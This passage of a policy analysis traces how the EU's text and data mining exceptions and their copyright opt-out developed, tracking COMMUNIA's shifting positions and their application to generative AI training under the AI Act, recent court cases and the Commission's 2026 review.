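Suppose a university, a journalist and a start-up each want to mine the same 10,000 web articles. All three have lawful access, and the owners of 1,500 articles have validly opted out. The university is doing scientific research; the other two have no connection to a research organisation. The table shows how many articles each could mine under the proposed or adopted mining exceptions, leaving aside older exceptions such as Article 5(1).

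| Rule | University | Journalist | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2016 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| COMMUNIA's amendment | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Council text, in a country that adopts Article 3a | 10,000 | 8,500, temporary copies only | 8,500, temporary copies only |
| Council text, in a country that does not | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Final law | 10,000 | 8,500 | 8,500 |

The opt-outs make no difference to the university. The journalist and the start-up can mine 8,500 more articles than under the Commission's proposal and 1,500 fewer than under COMMUNIA's. Under the Council's text, a start-up with offices in two countries might have been able to mine in one but not the other.

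The opt-out is a greater burden than these numbers show. The start-up has to check all 10,000 articles to find the 1,500 it must either leave out or ask to license. The missing articles are also unlikely to be a random sample. If they come mostly from large newspapers, a journalist studying press coverage loses the most important part of the material, while a university researcher asking the same question can use all of it.

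### Reactions to the deal

The day after the deal, the library association LIBER (2019) welcomed both mining exceptions as the first to reflect the data economy, but remained worried about the new rights for press publishers and the rules for platforms. In April, the library federation IFLA listed the mandatory Article 4 among ten battles won, and was relieved that lawmakers had dropped a proposed duty to delete mined datasets. It called the opt-out "a catch" and wanted national laws to ensure that opting out would be "the exception, not the rule".

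The software industry got its main request, a mandatory Article 3a, which BSA (2019) had urged the EU to adopt a week before the deal. EARE, the coalition BSA supported, was still defending the result years later. Its *Despite some shortcomings, the current European copyright framework remains fit for purpose* (2024) called the directive and its mining exception "the right instrument" for AI development in Europe. According to CREATe's *Agreement reached at final trilogue negotiation* (2019), CCIA called the deal a "lost opportunity", but it was judging the whole directive, including the duties of platforms.

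COMMUNIA was much harsher, calling the result "innovation- and user-hostile" because anyone who wanted to mine would have to work through complicated rules to find out whether they needed a licence, which would put many off. Hugenholtz largely agreed, writing that the opt-out left commercial miners "at the mercy of the content owners" and wondering whether Europe would have been better off with no mining exceptions at all. COMMUNIA had taken a similar view of the Estonian draft in 2017.

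These differences partly reflect whom each organisation spoke for. Libraries and universities could rely on Article 3, so an opt-out from Article 4 did little to limit their own research. COMMUNIA had campaigned for journalists, start-ups and civil society groups, most of which could rely only on Article 4.

### Was COMMUNIA consistent?

| Text | Mandatory? | Copies | How rightsholders opt out | COMMUNIA's verdict |
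|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian draft, late 2017 | No | Temporary | By contract, declaration or technical means | Worse than the existing uncertainty |
| Voss's first draft, May 2018 | Yes | Kept while needed for mining | Machine-readable format, or a central list for press publishers | Perhaps the closest attainable |
| Final law, 2019 | Yes | Kept while needed for mining | Machine-readable means for public online content; otherwise also by contract or declaration | "innovation- and user-hostile" |

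COMMUNIA consistently wanted an exception for anyone and any purpose, and it judged each version of the text inadequate by that standard. It also had good reason to prefer Voss's draft to the Estonian one, since his was mandatory, allowed copies to be kept longer and required opt-outs to be machine-readable.

COMMUNIA's verdict on the final law is harder to reconcile with its verdict on Voss's draft. The two texts are similar, and our three miners could have used the same number of articles under either. The final law was worse for miners in one respect, because recital 18 let website terms count as an opt-out. But COMMUNIA's stated complaint was that the rules were complicated, and Voss's draft was complicated too. It had one rule for research, another for works available online, a special opt-out for press publishers and a default for licences.

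The tone probably changed because COMMUNIA judged Voss's draft in June 2018 against the politically available alternatives, and the law in 2019 against COMMUNIA's own standard. It could sign letters for a mandatory Article 3a and still dislike the opt-out, since a mandatory exception was better than an optional one. But "hostile" was too strong a word for a rule that gave journalists and start-ups much more freedom to mine than the Commission had first proposed.

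## What the compromise came to mean for AI training

COMMUNIA next tried to influence the national laws that would put the directive into effect. In December 2019 it released guidelines on mining with LIBER, the association of research libraries. Benjamin White of LIBER and Maja Bogataj Jančič of COMMUNIA described the wide range of ways a member state could implement Articles 3 and 4, and said an ambitious government would treat data analytics as a foundation for machine learning and AI. LIBER was still disappointed with Article 4, which it expected to leave European start-ups with less data than competitors in the United States, China and Japan.

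COMMUNIA wanted governments to strengthen users' rights beyond what the directive required. In the introduction to its guidelines on the whole directive, it listed new copyright exceptions among the improvements and named the press publishers' right and upload filters as the problematic parts. This was milder than its language earlier in 2019, when it had used the phrase "innovation- and user-hostile".

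Governments followed the advice only in part. According to COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026), seventeen member states fully protect the research mining exception and two other exceptions from contract terms that would override them. Eight protect them partly, and two have no explicit protection. Twenty let researchers share copyrighted material with others, which the directive's mining exceptions do not require.

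### COMMUNIA's defence of the opt-out

Generative AI, which produces text, images or music, became a copyright issue after OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to the public in July 2022. Developers train such models on huge collections of works, many of them copied from the web. In 2023 COMMUNIA argued in its *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine* that the EU already had a suitable rule for this copying.

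COMMUNIA concluded that training a model met the directive's definition of mining, because training means finding correlations in data. Article 3 therefore covered universities and heritage institutions that trained models for research, and Article 4 covered everyone else, subject to the opt-out.

COMMUNIA then explained why the law should not require permission first. The open web has an enormous number of rightsholders, and many do not manage their rights. Developers could not get permission from rightsholders they cannot find, so those works would be unusable even if nobody objected. Under an opt-out, the works stay available, while rightsholders who care can refuse or negotiate a licence.

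The paper recommended that the EU keep both exceptions, including the opt-out for commercial uses, and require developers of generative models to disclose their training data. Creators could then find out how developers used their works and decide whether to opt out. COMMUNIA also wanted the Commission to help define technical standards for opting out.

In 2019 COMMUNIA complained that the complicated rules would discourage miners. In 2023 it called the same rules "forward-looking" and said the opt-out increased legal certainty for everyone, without mentioning its earlier verdict or explaining the change. The most likely reason is that the alternative had changed. In 2019 COMMUNIA was comparing Article 4 with an exception that had no opt-out, and in 2023 with a system in which developers would need permission for every work.

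The paper offers one link to COMMUNIA's older views, a recommendation that only registered works should get full copyright protection. An opt-out similarly requires owners to act to keep control, so COMMUNIA could support it without giving up its principles. But its claim about legal certainty has held up badly. In its 2026 submission, COMMUNIA told the Commission that developers of public-interest AI found Article 4 "considerably less certain" than Article 3.

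### How the AI Act uses Article 4

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must cover identifying and obeying opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. According to Recital 105, a company needs the rightsholder's authorisation to mine a work after a valid opt-out.

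If a newspaper opts out in a machine-readable form, a company collecting training data for an AI model has to detect this and either leave the articles out or buy a licence. If it copies them anyway, the newspaper may have a copyright claim. Separately, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, can examine whether the company's copyright policy meets the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the office's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026.

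The AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, which partly satisfies COMMUNIA's second recommendation. Companies have to list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped; smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A photographer whose work appears on an obscure site may not be able to tell from the summary whether that site was scraped.

The AI Act treats Article 4 as applying to AI training, because its requirement that companies obey Article 4 opt-outs would make little sense otherwise. But the Act did not amend the DSM Directive, and the Commission accepts that the Court of Justice will ultimately decide what Article 4 means.

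### Does Article 4 cover generative training?

The wording favours COMMUNIA because Article 4 allows mining for any purpose, and the definition of mining does not exclude analysis that produces a model. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, argues that both collecting a training corpus and copying it during a model's development fit the definition. The post treats the finished model's occasional repetition of a text as an incidental error.

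COMMUNIA also relied on the directive's history, claiming that the fight over mining had "always been about" machine learning. It cited a statement by 24 stakeholders, probably the June 2018 letter to Voss, which stressed the importance of mining to AI. It quoted Parliament's summary of the adopted directive, which says the negotiators agreed on Article 4 to help develop data analytics and artificial intelligence. This is good evidence that lawmakers had AI in mind, but it does not show that they had considered systems that generate songs or articles that might compete with the works they were trained on.

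Opponents mostly rely on the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. Under the test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that no exception covering all AI training could pass. It contrasts a tool that helps doctors make diagnoses with a service whose songs compete with songs made by people. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which is separate from the EU, has raised the same doubt. The guest post replies that the test requires economic evidence about the particular use.

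Voss went further in his original 2025 draft report for Parliament, asserting that generative training fell outside the existing framework altogether, according to COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Act. The three-step test is a better objection, but it is strongest against models that displace the works they were trained on, so it does not justify excluding all generative training.

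Three court cases have tested these arguments. In the first, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles datasets for AI training. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024. SAA, a European body for audiovisual authors, reports that the court applied the research exception even though companies used the dataset commercially. The appeal court considered only the preparatory copying. According to Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training*, it deliberately left open whether the exception covers the training that follows.

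In the second case, GEMA, a German collecting society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. According to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026), a Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's models had used the lyrics unlawfully. GEMA had argued that the models memorised and reproduced the lyrics, and Mondaq describes such memorisation as going beyond text and data mining. This challenges the assumption in COMMUNIA's 2023 paper that models do not store copies of the works used to train them. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a developer could respect every opt-out and still infringe copyright because its model has memorised some works that were not opted out.

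The third case, *Like Company v Google*, is the first on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*, the publisher argues that Article 4 does not apply because training caused economic harm and did not serve scientific research. The second argument is weak because Article 4 does not require a research purpose. Google says that Gemini does not store articles and that any similarity is incidental, but its lawyer accepted at the hearing that memorisation of text cannot be completely ruled out in such systems, as Hong reported for Courthouse News.

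On 3 November 2026 the Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Szpunar, advised it not to answer the questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges. He considered the questions hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also found that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers.

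He discussed training anyway, warning that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. He concluded that training does involve copying, but that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading of the mining exception. In *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Cornelißen summarises his position as allowing training in most cases under Article 4, provided that developers have lawful access. They could not, for example, take works from obvious pirate sites.

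This supports COMMUNIA's reading, but it may not settle the matter. If the judges follow the Advocate General's advice, they will not rule on training, only on what happens when a chatbot retrieves news articles to answer a user. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the chatbot may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it does this. The judgment was still pending in early December 2026.

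### Can opt-outs work on a large scale?

The LAION case also tested how a rightsholder can opt out. Kneschke relied on a sentence in the terms and conditions of the photo agency's website. The first Hamburg court suggested, without having to decide the point, that ordinary language might count as machine-readable if software could detect it. The appeal court set a stricter standard, requiring that a machine be able to interpret the opt-out, and found that Kneschke had not shown that a machine could interpret his in 2021.

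The ruling may matter less for recent copying, because language models can now interpret a sentence in a legal notice. News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright* (2026), submitted on behalf of more than 2,700 news brands, says that most publishers have reserved their rights for years, including through their terms and conditions. It argues that the directive requires developers to respect reservations written in ordinary language. Recital 18 partly supports this argument, since it mentions terms and conditions, but a developer crawling millions of sites would have to find and interpret a differently worded notice on each.

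The usual technical alternative is robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Software can read it easily, but it applies to a site, not to a work. A photographer can block crawlers from her own site, but if a magazine has licensed the same picture and does not block them, a crawler can obey both sites' rules and still copy the picture from the magazine's site.

A central registry could solve this by storing a digital fingerprint of the picture, so that software could recognise the picture wherever it appeared. In July 2026 the European Commission was finishing a study of such a registry. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposed an EU registry and a common standard. COMMUNIA had asked for centrally listed, machine-readable opt-outs in 2018, and renewed its call for action in 2023 in *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training*.

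It is harder to establish whether developers obey existing opt-outs. News Media Europe cites a study by NDP Nieuwsmedia, the Dutch publishers' association, that found crawlers did not respect robots.txt opt-outs at all. It also cites a 2024 Utrecht University study that found publishers' content in ChatGPT's training data, which researchers later replicated in six other countries.

Neither study settles the question. The Dutch one comes from an interested party, and News Media Europe reports its result without figures. The Utrecht finding shows the content was in the training data, but not how it got there. A developer may have collected an article before the publisher opted out, or copied it from another site. News Media Europe itself complains that illegal sites republish paywalled articles without any opt-out. Creative Commons, which does not represent publishers, also says existing tools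 such as robots.txt are not respected, though it gives no measurements.

Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, and to respect other protocols once standards bodies or an EU process approve them. But according to News Media Europe, AI companies told a Commission workshop in June 2026 that the available protocols, including one designed specifically for reserving text and data mining rights, were not yet developed enough.

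The technology industry agrees that the opt-out system needs standards. *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), a post for the Disruptive Competition Project, opposes making companies follow ineffective opt-out methods and prefers international standards. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded study, supports the opt-out but says it needs standardised, machine-readable reservations. Site owners could already express an opt-out, but five years after the deadline for national laws implementing the directive, there was no agreed standard for doing so, and rightsholders had no reliable way to check whether companies complied.

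### Parliament's report and the Commission's review

Voss, who had led Parliament's work on the directive, began a report on copyright and generative AI in June 2025. Days before the Legal Affairs Committee voted on it in January 2026, COMMUNIA urged members to reject it. Voss had claimed that training fell outside the law, but by then a compromise had replaced that claim with a reference to "ambiguities" in the mining exceptions. COMMUNIA thought the new wording was better but still unhelpful.

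COMMUNIA also opposed the demand for an itemised list of every protected work used in training, which it considered impossible to produce for large datasets. This was a narrower idea of transparency than the one in its 2023 paper, where it said creators should be able to know which of their works developers had used.

The committee adopted the report with changes. In a second post, COMMUNIA said that some of the changes reflected concerns it and others had raised. It welcomed the removal of a proposal for immediate mandatory compensation and the recognition that the exceptions cover AI training. It still objected to a passage that would give press and news media "full control" over AI uses of their content. If lawmakers acted on this, newspapers might no longer need to opt out, because developers would need their explicit consent.

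The full Parliament approved the report on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026). Authors' societies welcomed it in GESAC's *Plenary vote* (2026) as a call for legislation to protect creators. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) called the result "disappointing" and incoherent, but welcomed the support for COMMUNIA's reading of the mining exceptions. The report does not bind the Commission.

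The Commission was already preparing its review of the DSM Directive and invited evidence until 25 June 2026. COMMUNIA asked it to propose a law confirming that AI training counts as text and data mining under Articles 3 and 4. It also wanted the law to make clear that research organisations relying on Article 3 may release their models and datasets under open licences. Many publicly funded projects must use such licences, and COMMUNIA reported that some avoid relying on Article 3 because the licences would let companies use the results commercially.

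News Media Europe opposed any broadening of the research exception, fearing that commercial AI companies would use it to avoid asking for permission. COMMUNIA's proposal does create this risk. Opt-outs do not affect Article 3, so a university could train a model on articles whose publishers had opted out and then release the model. A company could build a product on it, although the company could not have mined the articles itself. COMMUNIA did not propose a safeguard against this, but without a clarification like COMMUNIA's, publicly funded researchers may be unable to publish what they make.

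News Media Europe and COMMUNIA were closer on the question of proof. News Media Europe wanted courts to presume that a company had used a work if there were credible signs of it, unless the company could show otherwise. In March COMMUNIA had called the rebuttable presumption in Parliament's report "more proportionate" than the irrebuttable one in the original draft. CEPIC (2026), which represents picture agencies, asked for more effective opt-outs.

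COMMUNIA had moved some way from its old position that nobody should have to pay to mine text and data. It now proposed a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The proceeds would support libraries, scientific repositories, projects such as Wikipedia and public-interest AI, and would not compensate rightsholders for individual copies. In *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), Open Future, a think tank that Paul Keller co-founded, suggested collective payments to rightsholders instead. It argued that licensing deals mostly involve the largest AI developers and the largest rightsholders, and cannot cover most of the works used in training.

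The Commission held a second, more targeted consultation from 29 September to 3 November 2026. It covered AI and scientific research, among other subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reports that Germany and ten other countries urged the Commission to propose new copyright legislation two weeks after the consultation closed. By 3 December the group had grown to thirteen and wanted rules making AI companies pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). A levy could achieve this while leaving developers free to mine without permission, but a duty to obtain licences would end the opt-out system that COMMUNIA now defends.
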